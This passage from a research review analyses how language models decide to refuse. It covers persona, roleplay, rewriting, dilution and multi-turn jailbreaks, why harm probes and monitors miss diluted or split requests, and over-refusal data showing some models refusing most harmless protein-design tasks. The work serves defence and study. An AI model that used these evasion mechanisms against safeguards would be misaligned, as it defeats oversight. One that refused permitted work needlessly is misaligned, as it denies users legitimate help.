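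Neither study measures these weights separately. Kwon compared different requests instead of removing words from the same ones, and Karne's rewriting probably removed alarming words as well as making the aim less explicit. Zhang and colleagues changed single words and showed that vocabulary has some effect on borderline requests. Deleting a whole phrase, such as "without getting caught", lowered refusal of harmless prompts by 4 to 50 percentage points. Such a phrase contains no especially violent word but strongly suggests a bad aim. Deleting it also changes the request, so some of that fall may be justified.

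### The same task with a more dangerous subject

The biology benchmark *RefusalBench* comes closer to varying danger alone. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues published it in May 2026, and it is unrelated to the earlier *RefusalBench*, which used flawed source texts. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The first concerns an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a serious pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from a pathogen under the strictest controls. Nineteen models responded to each prompt five times. Overall, they refused 20% of the first version, 34% of the second and 42% of the third.

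The benchmark also has 15 control prompts with an openly harmful aim and no legitimate research purpose. They cover the same kind of high-risk subject as the third version. The table shows refusal rates for six of the models.

| Model | Human protein | Serious pathogen | Highest-risk subject | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
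| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 89.3% |

Grok's refusals rose steeply with the risk of the subject, while Kimi refused nearly everything. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the human-protein tasks more than twice as often as Opus 4.5, and both refused every task at the highest risk level. A lower refusal threshold on the same harm reading would produce this pattern.

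Gemini and Nemotron rarely refused until the request stated a harmful aim. This is consistent with a harm signal that depends heavily on explicit wording, but it could also be reasonable judgment, because a stated wish to cause harm is evidence of danger. Gemini was also more cautious than its refusal rate suggests, since it gave only partial answers, with caveats, to 64% of the highest-risk prompts.

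Even Grok's pattern doesn't prove that the model assesses danger. The versions of a task have to name different proteins and organisms, so a model that had only learned a list of dangerous names would behave much the same way.

The researchers also examined whether refusal depends on the type of task, ranking eight types before the tests by how directly someone could apply the output. They compared refusal rates across these types for the four Anthropic models, using only the human-protein versions. The models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Refusal rates generally rose with the ranking, although three types in the middle were in reverse order. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.976, but its rankings and refusal rates give 0.88.

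This looks like graded judgment about how a person could use the answer, which is the interpretation Weidener and colleagues favour. They say they cannot rule out a response to keywords, because they did not paraphrase the prompts or remove particular words. They also tested only five structure-prediction prompts and eight enzyme-design prompts. More importantly, all of these prompts were harmless, so the result shows which tasks cause the most over-refusal. A model that accurately measured danger would have refused very few of these prompts.

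When the subject was a serious pathogen, the Anthropic models refused every request in seven types of task but only 35% of programming requests. The pathogen's name alone was therefore not enough to cause a refusal, which counts against the simplest keyword explanation.

It is unclear whether these results reflect the models' own harm readings. On the openly harmful prompts, all Anthropic refusals came from a content filter. In the main test, 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same stated reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of standard refusal messages rather than case-by-case reasoning. They attribute the results to Anthropic's deployed service as a whole, which may include filters before or after the model.

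### Refusal across levels of harm

If refusal has a threshold on danger, it should become much more common at some point on a scale from harmless to harmful requests. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote or collected 300 requests on ten topics at five levels of harm. The first level contains safe educational questions, the third contains borderline requests, and the fifth contains clearly harmful ones from AdvBench. Four models predicted whether they would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation.

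Refusal jumped from 0.3% at the third level to 57% at the fourth, which Gondil describes as likely harmful. A threshold explains this jump better than it explains Reblitz-Richardson's small test of OLMo-3, where refusal barely rose with severity. But the levels may not be equally spaced. If the fourth is much more harmful than the third, a gradual response would also produce a large jump.

Gondil also argues that the transition is sharp because each model had at most one request with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. The design largely guarantees this result, since each request came in three wordings with one response to each, and its refusal rate could normally be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The number of requests that got mixed responses is a better sign of how sharp the transition is. GPT-5.2 had 75 of these among its 300 requests, and the two Claude models had 32 to 38. Because the wording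 changed between attempts, the mixed responses could be due to chance, phrasing or both.

The models predicted their own behaviour well for requests they treated consistently, and much less well for the others. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| How often the model refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
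| 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

When a model's behaviour varies, no fixed prediction can match every response, so some errors are unavoidable. But Claude Sonnet 4's errors were mostly in one direction. In 60 of its 63 wrong predictions, it predicted a refusal and then answered. Its error rate was 20.7% at the fourth level, compared with 9.0% at the third. Gondil suggests that models recognise the fourth-level requests as harmful but refuse only at a higher level of harm than they expect. The same pattern would also appear if recognising harm did not always lead to refusal.

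### What people count as harmful

These studies treat the level of danger as known, but people often disagree about it. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite thousands of prompts at 11 intended levels of harm, from 0 for harmless to 1 for unambiguously harmful. They selected 150 of the rewritten prompts, mostly from the middle of the scale, and asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful each one was from 0 to 100. The study did not test whether models refused the prompts.

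The ratings rose with the intended level (rank correlation 0.59). The correlation is only moderate, though the focus on middling prompts probably lowered it, since extreme cases are easier to rank. It is still a reason to be cautious about severity scales like Gondil's, where the researcher assigns the levels. People disagreed most about prompts between levels 0.4 and 0.8. One such prompt asked which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm, which could be a research question or a sign of risk.

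Some of the disagreement was systematic. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. The type of harm mattered more than these personal traits. Harm to children, self-harm and crime raised the ratings, whereas psychological and social harm went with lower ones. Models may weigh types of harm differently, since Park and colleagues found that the parts of hate and adult content outside the general harm direction had the largest effects on models' judgments.

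This kind of disagreement limits how well any single harm reading can work. A threshold has to fall somewhere in the range where requests are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and Li and colleagues found that people disagreed most across much of that range. They also tested how well models could predict the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. WildGuard's safe-or-unsafe labels were off by 0.40 on average, slightly worse than random guesses at 0.39, while its probabilities were off by 0.36. GPT-5's average error was 0.195 when it had examples of how a particular person had rated other prompts, and 0.256 when it had examples of average ratings instead.

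## Diluted and blended harmful content

A dangerous request can have a low harm reading because of what surrounds it. In *dilution*, harmful content is only a small share of what the model attends to. Researchers reported in October 2025 that refusal weakened as this share shrank. In *blending*, the model's internal state lies between a typical harmful state and a typical harmless one. Other researchers reported in August 2025 that a model could answer when in such a state. In *splitting*, a user spreads the harm over several requests, none of which looks dangerous alone.

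The threshold account predicts a low harm reading whenever a model gives a dangerous answer to a diluted or blended request. If the reading is high, the model must have recognised the harm and still failed to refuse, which the two-step model allows.

### How averaging lowers a reading

The attention step collects information from earlier tokens as a weighted average. Suppose a share $p$ of the weight goes to harmful tokens, whose average reading is $H$, and the rest goes to harmless tokens, whose average reading is $B$. The combined reading is

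$$h = p\,H + (1-p)\,B$$

In the earlier two-number example, harmful requests averaged 6.4, harmless ones averaged 1.4, and the model refused above 4. The combined reading passes 4 only if harmful tokens get more than 52% of the weight. A model can learn to attend heavily to harmful tokens, so they can get that much weight even when they make up very little of the text. In this invented case, each of 20 harmful tokens gets 50 times the weight of a harmless one.

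| Harmless tokens | Weight on harmful tokens | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.4 | refuses |
| 480 | 68% | 4.8 | refuses |
| 980 | 51% | 3.9 | answers |

The same formula applies to blending, except that $p$ now measures how far the state lies towards the harmful average. The midpoint between (1, 1) and (4, 5) is (2.5, 3), which projects to 3.9, so the model would answer.

A model that used the highest reading at any token would refuse in all three rows. Real models have many attention heads and layers and could approximate either method, so the arithmetic shows only that dilution is possible.

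### Dilution in harm detectors

The clearest measurements of dilution come from detectors, not from models' own refusals. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts were extremely long and consisted mostly of harmless code.

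| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest token score from each attention head | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

Averaging made the probes nearly useless on long prompts, while taking the highest score caused many false alarms because each token was another chance for a mistake. If each token in a 900,000-token prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, about 59% of such prompts would cause one. Short windows avoid most of both problems, because a single odd token can't trigger the probe and distant harmless text can't dilute the score.

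Training can also help a probe detect harm in long prompts. An attention-weighted probe that was also trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks, though training it took 22 times the resources. A language model might likewise learn to keep a harm signal strong in a long prompt. The long and short attacks contained different requests, so length may not explain the whole difference, but it is probably the main reason the plain average missed 99% of long attacks and 14% of short ones.

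### Traces that remain at earlier tokens

A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so text added after a harmful request can't change the activations within the request, even if it stops the model from refusing. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that relies on this fact.

Hu and colleagues first took 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one and checked whether the model refused. Unsurprisingly, copying worked well at the harmful word. It also worked well at the tokens just after that word, but only in the middle layers, so the model seems to have done some processing there. The effect then weakened before partly recovering at the last token. They call this pattern the *refusal trajectory*.

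Their detector scans activations across several layers and all tokens for short local patterns, and keeps the strongest match. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, leaving out known jailbreaks, and tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of detection rates across the models.

| Test | Trajectory detector | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 98–99% | 93–99% |
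| Forced helpful opening | 99% | 68–97% |
| Added string found by optimisation | 85–97% | 64–83% |
| Automatically written jailbreaks in ordinary language | 99–100% | 32–99% |

The results in the second and third rows are less impressive than they look, because neither attack changes the request's own activations. The last row is more informative, since text in front of a request can change how the model processes it. When the team replaced the strongest match with an average in Llama 3.1 8B, detection of these jailbreaks fell from 100% to 0%, even after they reset the threshold. Detection of plain requests fell only from 98% to 93%. Dilution is probably the reason, as Hu and colleagues argue.

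The results suggest that many successful jailbreaks produce a detectable signal of harm that doesn't lead the model to refuse. Whether this contradicts the threshold account depends on which reading the threshold applies to. A cut-off on the highest reading at any token would have stopped most of these attacks, while a cut-off on the final reading would not. Hu and colleagues describe the signal as a sign of refusal, but they designed the detector to identify malicious intent, so it may be detecting harm that the model recognised without starting to refuse.

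The detection rates also come with many false alarms, because the team set the detector to flag 10% of XSTest's harmless questions, though the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. When an attacker optimised against the detector, it still caught 84.3% of prompts, and the ones it missed had often lost their harmful meaning. The detector doesn't work when the model fails to interpret the request, as with some encoded text. The team has not tested it on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

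### Three patterns before the reply

Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals in three kinds of successful jailbreak to find out which one fails. They measured the harm signal at the last token of the request and the refusal signal at the marker after it. The table covers layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the harm and refusal directions are nearly at right angles.

| Request | Harm reading | Refusal reading | Fits a threshold on harm? |
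|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | High | High | Yes |
| Jailbreak with a persona | High | Low | No |
| Jailbreak by automated rewriting | Below harmless requests | High | Yes |
| Jailbreak formatted as code | Near harmless requests | Near harmless requests | Yes |

In two of the three cases, the model answered when its harm reading was low. In the persona case, it seems to have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The rewritten requests are the attack mentioned earlier that doesn't fit a threshold on the refusal signal. They also don't fit the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

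There is some reason to doubt the low harm reading for rewritten requests. It was among the lowest in the first few layers, where a model has processed little of a request's meaning, so it may mostly reflect vocabulary or the last few characters there. Chua and colleagues found the harm direction by contrasting AdvBench's blunt instructions with ordinary conversation, so a polite rewrite could have a low reading because of its style.

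They found the refusal direction by contrasting the same two sets of prompts, rather than by contrasting refused requests with answered ones. A high reading may therefore mean that the model still represented harm at the later position, not that it was about to refuse. That would make the second jailbreak less puzzling, but it would also mean the model had recognised the harm after all.

The patterns are less distinct in Qwen-2.5-7B. Code-formatted requests again looked harmless, but persona and rewritten requests had moderate to high readings on both directions. The model still answered them, so neither kind clearly supports a threshold on harm.

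Both readings recovered once the model was writing its reply. They recovered most for the persona and rewriting attacks, reaching about the level seen for plainly harmful requests, and rose only moderately for code. Chua and colleagues plotted each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look stronger than it would at a typical token. Still, a model can apparently fail to detect that a request is harmful and then detect the harm in its own answer.

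### Refusal that fails after recognition

Chowdhury and colleagues quantified the persona pattern in roleplay experiments by measuring how much of the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests remained, where 1 means all of it. When roleplay stopped a refusal, 0.75 to 0.80 of the contrast remained at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 remained at the start of the reply. The model therefore often refused with less than a third of the usual contrast at that point, which fits a threshold on a late signal much better than one on the harm signal at the request.

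The late signal also has a causal effect on refusal. At the best settings, restoring the missing contrast just before the reply brought back refusal in every case, although the team built and tested this correction on the same requests. A related edit that reversed the effect of the fictional scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so some of the restored refusals may come from making the model more likely to refuse requests in general.

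*SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar failure in a system that saves computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. In one example, skipping the next layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. The rate may not apply to ordinary models, which run every layer, but the example shows that a model's decision can change after the harm is detectable.

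### Training the two signals to rise together

*HARC*, Chua and colleagues' method for training the two directions to become active together, adds a penalty whenever either reading for a harmful prompt is below a margin $m$:

$$L = \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\; m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and $m$ is 0.5. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ is 0.7 and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and training raises the refusal reading. For harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive reading. It applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, to use the late recovery. The formula trains the model to produce both readings on the same prompts, although each term depends on only one of them.

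A judge model rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average rating rescaled from 0 to 1. The paper calls these scores success rates, but they are not the share of requests that succeeded.

| Kind of attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Persuasion | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
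| Fictional scenes | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Code format | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Code-formatted requests improved least, as expected if the training can only strengthen an existing signal. Unfortunately, the team did not report scores for the persona attack, where harm was high and refusal low, even though the method should fix that failure most directly.

Without the new penalties, the examples of explicit refusals and a term that preserves normal behaviour lowered Llama's average score across three of the attacks from 0.49 to 0.23. The full method lowered it to 0.12. Qwen's average fell from 0.63 to 0.40 without the penalties and to 0.17 with them. The penalties therefore account for roughly 30% of the improvement in Llama and half in Qwen.

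Unlike the smaller models, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model refused more harmless prompts after the training. Its refusal rate on one of the two over-refusal tests rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

### Harm spread over a conversation

Splitting differs from dilution because each request may actually be harmless on its own. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines splitting as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, though none does so individually. A low harm reading for each request can therefore be accurate. *TRACE* (2026), a scale for judging whole conversations, has a separate level for cases where the conversation is clearly heading in a harmful direction but a helpful answer to the latest message would not be harmful.

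A threshold could still work if the model kept a running total. Let $s_k$ be the harm score of request $k$, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the previous total that the model retains:

$$S_k = \lambda\, S_{k-1} + s_k$$

Suppose every request scores 0.4 and the threshold is 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the total passes the threshold at the fourth request. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it never exceeds 0.8, so the model never refuses. But a higher $\lambda$, which retains more of the earlier scores, would also make the model eventually refuse a novelist who asks many mildly sensitive questions.

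The evidence on whether harm builds up inside models is mixed. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that it seems to decrease as a conversation goes on. They studied five conversations that gradually led Llama 3 8B, or a version with extra safety training, to a harmful answer. They kept that answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. As they included more turns, a probe generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, with the sharpest fall usually between one turn and two. When they replaced the conversation with a plain statement of the goal, the same answer looked more harmful.

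Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested three automated attack methods on three models and concluded nearly the opposite, that these attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart in later turns, especially when the model had the whole history. The harm direction was only weakly aligned with a direction separating successful attacks from failed ones.

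The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied probes trained on single requests to the tokens of the answer, while Husieva and Alvarez took readings at the end of the user's message and got their best results from directions found in conversations. A detector can also separate harmful conversations from harmless ones when both have low readings. If harmful conversations all scored 0.5 and harmless ones 0.1, the detector could separate them perfectly, yet a model with a refusal threshold of 1 would answer both. The second study therefore doesn't rule out a threshold, and Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

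Outside monitors can detect harmful goals split across requests fairly well, but often not at the right time. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on transcripts of AI agents, with harmful goals divided into three to thirteen requests. The better monitors gave a harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a harmless one about 95% of the time. But every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm after the agent's first harmful step but before the goal was complete. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that escalated over a conversation, compared with 9% of short ones.

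Judging the answer together with the request should help, because the harm often becomes visible only when the model puts the pieces together. *THRD* (2026), a defence for conversations, checks replies because one partly helpful answer, though rarely a serious failure, can show where the conversation is heading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested the idea against people trying to get past the safeguards, sometimes by spreading a request over harmless-looking parts of one prompt. A classifier that judged answers in context had 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries, while an older system that judged prompts and answers separately had 13 in 695,000. The newer system's failure rate was about half as high, but with so few failures, a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

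### Which failures a threshold on harm explains

A threshold on harm best explains the failures on code-formatted requests, which looked harmless in both models before the reply. It also plausibly explains Bullwinkel and colleagues' conversations, if their probes work properly on long exchanges. It can't explain the persona and roleplay failures, because the harm signal at the request stayed strong. Splitting a harmful task across requests is a different kind of failure, because even a perfect reading of each request would not reveal the goal, and a model can't combine requests from separate conversations.

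Dilution is the hardest case to classify because the harm signal can be strong at the harmful words but weak by the time the model starts to reply. Measuring only at the harmful words suggests that the model recognised the harm, while measuring only at the start of the reply suggests that it didn't. Researchers could keep a harmful request fixed, vary the amount of harmless text around it, and measure the signal at both positions along with the refusal rate. If added text weakens the signal at the request itself, the model is failing to recognise the harm. If the signal weakens only later, it is being lost before the model decides whether to refuse. None of the defensive studies above makes that comparison.

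## Moving the threshold or replacing it

If a model answers dangerous requests because their harm signal stays just below a threshold, the simplest remedy is to lower the threshold, but the model will then refuse more harmless requests. Researchers have tried to avoid this by strengthening the signal inside the model, or by training it on similar requests, some of which it should answer and others refuse. A more radical alternative is to judge the answer instead of the request.

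### The price of a lower threshold

*Signal detection theory* describes the trade-off with two numbers. *Discriminability*, written $d'$, is how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The *criterion*, written $c$, is how reluctant the model is to refuse at all. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses (hits) and $FA$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses (false alarms). Then

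$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

where $z$ turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.9) = 1.28$ and $z(0.1) = -1.28$. Compare two invented models:

| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Second model | 0.95 | 0.18 | 2.56 | −0.36 |

The second model refuses more readily than the first but is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so it looks safer on a test of harmful requests. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the second model answers 5 of them while the first answers 10, but it also refuses 1,782 harmless requests while the first refuses 990. That tradeoff might be good for requests about biological weapons and bad for requests about lock-picking.

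The noisy threshold from earlier explains why $d'$ stays the same. If harmful requests have an average score of $s_{\text{harm}}$ and harmless ones $s_{\text{safe}}$, with noise of size $\sigma$, then

$$d' = \frac{s_{\text{harm}} - s_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma}, \qquad c = \frac{t - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{\text{harm}} + s_{\text{safe}})}{\sigma}$$

The threshold $t$ appears only in the formula for $c$, so lowering it can't improve discriminability.

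A model must refuse many more harmless requests to catch partly activated concepts. In Karne's experiment, the indirect requests that Gemma answered scored roughly a quarter of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one. The first model would refuse dangerous requests at that level 26% of the time, and the second 39%. To refuse 90% of them, a model with the same $d'$ would need a threshold so low that it also refused 74% of harmless requests. This is the best objection to lowering the threshold, because the requests it is meant to catch are the ones closest to harmless requests.

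### What a system prompt changes

Developers can try to make a model more cautious by rewriting its system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth measured whether this improves discriminability or only shifts the criterion. They tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had vague, explicit and very explicit versions. The users' requests stayed the same.

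The prompts mainly shifted the criterion. Effect sizes are given as partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. The family of prompt had an effect of .286 on the criterion and .080 on discriminability. More explicit instructions also made the models more willing to refuse (.188) but had no significant effect on discriminability (.014). Differences between the models had a far larger effect on discriminability (.914). Choosing a different model would therefore usually have more effect than rewriting the prompt.

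Even the shift in the criterion was modest. All 13 models refused more readily when prompts prioritised refusal than when they prioritised answering, and the average criterion fell from 0.553 to 0.302. At a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the study's average, this drop would raise hits from about 74% to 82% and false alarms from 4% to 7%.

There is much less evidence for the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They received only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, while the ten open models each received 850. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all the models were unsafe, so changing one response to an unsafe request moves the hit rate for that prompt by 12.5 points, and the proprietary models' individual $d'$ values are not very reliable. The main result held when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted every model to those 28 requests (.215 against .060) and when they excluded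 the proprietary models (.360 against .063).

A more serious objection is that the analysis counts a safe alternative or a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so a prompt that replaced flat refusals with safe alternatives would seem to make discriminability worse. The labels for such responses are also unreliable. A human rater agreed with the automated labels on 72 of 105 responses, and most of the disagreements involved safe help. The study therefore gives good evidence that system prompts change how often models refuse, but weaker evidence about whether they make responses safer.

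### Amplifying a refusal feature

Another approach is to raise the signal inside the model. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues did this with Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active while the model refused a single request for weapon-making instructions, then tested which of those features made the model refuse other unsafe prompts more often. They fixed the most effective feature at a high value during every response.

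The table shows the results at two strengths for prompts from the WildGuard test set, which includes disguised requests. The values of $d'$ and $c$ follow from the two refusal rates.

| Feature strength | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | $d'$ | $c$ | General knowledge score | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 1.76 | 0.67 | 68.8% | 82.5% |
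| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 1.56 | −0.54 | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 1.28 | −1.12 | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering at the higher strength reduced the average success rate of an attack that builds up over several turns from 56% to 33% across five harmful topics. But in signal-detection terms, it greatly lowered the criterion (the model refused more readily) and worsened discriminability (the model was less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones). A simpler remedy, a system prompt asking the model to consider safety, reduced the same attack's success rate to 29% and left knowledge and maths scores almost unchanged, although it also increased over-refusal.

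The fall in general ability is surprising because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to those tests. The steered model made more mistakes, and on the multiple-choice knowledge test it picked option C far more often than any other. Amplifying a feature for philosophy did similar or greater damage, so the cause is probably the steering rather than a conflict between safety and ability.

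The effects were smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the team used a lower strength. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80% and refusals of safe ones from 3% to 12%, so $d'$ barely changed (from 2.12 to 2.02). Maths scores still fell by 18 points.

The best objection to this remedy is that it adds the same push to every request, so it works like a lower threshold with side effects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is uncertain about a prompt. That would protect plainly harmless requests, but it needs a classifier that can detect faint signs of harm, and the monitors in Karne's experiment were worst at detecting harm in the requests the model wrongly answered. HARC's training method avoids the uniform push by raising the harm and refusal readings only on prompts labelled harmful.

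### Restoring what an attack takes away

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, chose features in a way that bears more directly on partial activation. Some attacks place a harmful request, word for word, inside a longer text. The team compared the features at the request's own tokens with and without that surrounding text. Write $\bar{z}_i$ for the average feature strengths when request $i$ stands alone, and $\tilde{z}_i$ for the averages at the same tokens inside the attack. The average difference over $N$ requests is

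$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\bar{z}_i - \tilde{z}_i)$$

A statistical test then selects the features that change consistently. When the model is in use, the method adds a multiple of $\Delta$ to only those features. For instance, if a feature for fraud averaged 0.9 in the plain requests and 0.4 in the attacks, the method would add a multiple of 0.5. It also lowers features that the attacks tend to raise.

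Assogba and colleagues tested four models with up to 9 billion parameters on twelve kinds of attack, seven of which they had not used to select features. Six of those seven reword the request, so the method could not have learned from them directly. It still balanced safety and general ability better on the unfamiliar attacks than steering along ordinary directions. It also preserved general knowledge much better than amplifying one refusal feature had. They attribute earlier failures to using only a handful of features, since their own method often needed tens or hundreds. When they compared whole prompts instead of matching tokens, general ability fell much faster as safety improved, so making the comparison at the request itself seems to matter.

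The models became worse at following instructions roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. The safety score uses the StrongREJECT criteria, so some of the gain could come from useless answers instead of more refusals. The three measures of general ability cover knowledge, instruction-following and fluency, but not refusals of harmless requests. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate $d'$ or tell how much of the improvement comes from a change in criterion. The team also did not test attacks designed with the defence in mind, which are the hardest test for such a defence.

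### Training on both sides of the boundary

Raising $d'$ requires teaching a model what distinguishes similar requests. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They first trained it only on examples of refusal. Refusals of the targeted requests rose from 9% to 85%, but refusals of XSTest's safe questions also rose, from 2% to 74%. Most of those questions are not about political persuasion, so the training had made the model more likely to refuse in general.

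The team then added the harmless halves of *boundary pairs*. Each pair has a harmful request and a harmless one on nearly the same subject, but the user wants something different in each. The results below are for 1,539 pairs kept out of training.

| Training | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without harmless halves | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.84 | −0.48 |
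| With harmless halves | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.89 | 0.29 |

The model's refusal threshold rose, which explains the small loss on harmful requests, but the model also became much better at distinguishing them from harmless ones. If a developer lowered the threshold until the model again refused 91.9% of the harmful halves, it would refuse only about 7% of the harmless ones, assuming normally distributed noise. None of the steering experiments produced a similar gain.

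The choice of harmless examples matters too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the phrases in harmful training data that come to trigger refusals and writes harmless requests around them. In programming, for example, "inject" and "execute" can signal an attack or be ordinary technical terms. Training on these requests reduced over-refusal more than training on a general collection of harmless instructions, and needed fewer examples. Harmless requests at the same levels of explicitness as the harmful ones similarly helped Karne's retrained guard.

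Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, used a model's activations to look for harmless prompts that models would refuse. They calculated a direction from harmful prompts to harmless prompts that several models had refused, then selected the new harmless prompts furthest along it. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 61% of prompts on a benchmark selected this way, compared with 6% of the pool they came from. The selection was much less effective for other models. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 2.1% and 1.6%, respectively.

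Training on the selected prompts helped only a little. The refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard subset fell from 76.5% to 73.8% in a Llama 2 model and from 52.3% to 49.5% in a Qwen2.5 model. Training on randomly chosen prompts gave about half that improvement. Pan and colleagues compared the trained models only on harmless prompts, so the models could have become better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones, or just less likely to refuse in general.

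The strongest objection to boundary training is that a model may learn features peculiar to the training set instead of the boundary. The same program wrote the training and test pairs in *Safety for Whom?*, though from different source prompts, and its harmless requests may share a style that real users' requests lack. The experiment also covers only one topic and mostly one model. Boundary pairs contrast a stated harmful aim with a harmless one, but an indirect request may have the same wording whether the user's aim is harmful or not, and training cannot teach a model to tell identical requests apart.

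### Judging the answer instead of the request

For such requests, a developer can ask what the answer would enable. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows why with two requests for the same technical details about igniting material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 had learned to refuse or comply according to the user's apparent intent. It fully answered the request phrased as an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. In its written reasoning, o3 treated the first as a technical calculation and the second as help with an explosive device.

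Safe-completion training replaces the choice between refusing and complying with three options: a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous details, or a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores how safe the response is under OpenAI's policy, and another scores how helpful it is. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

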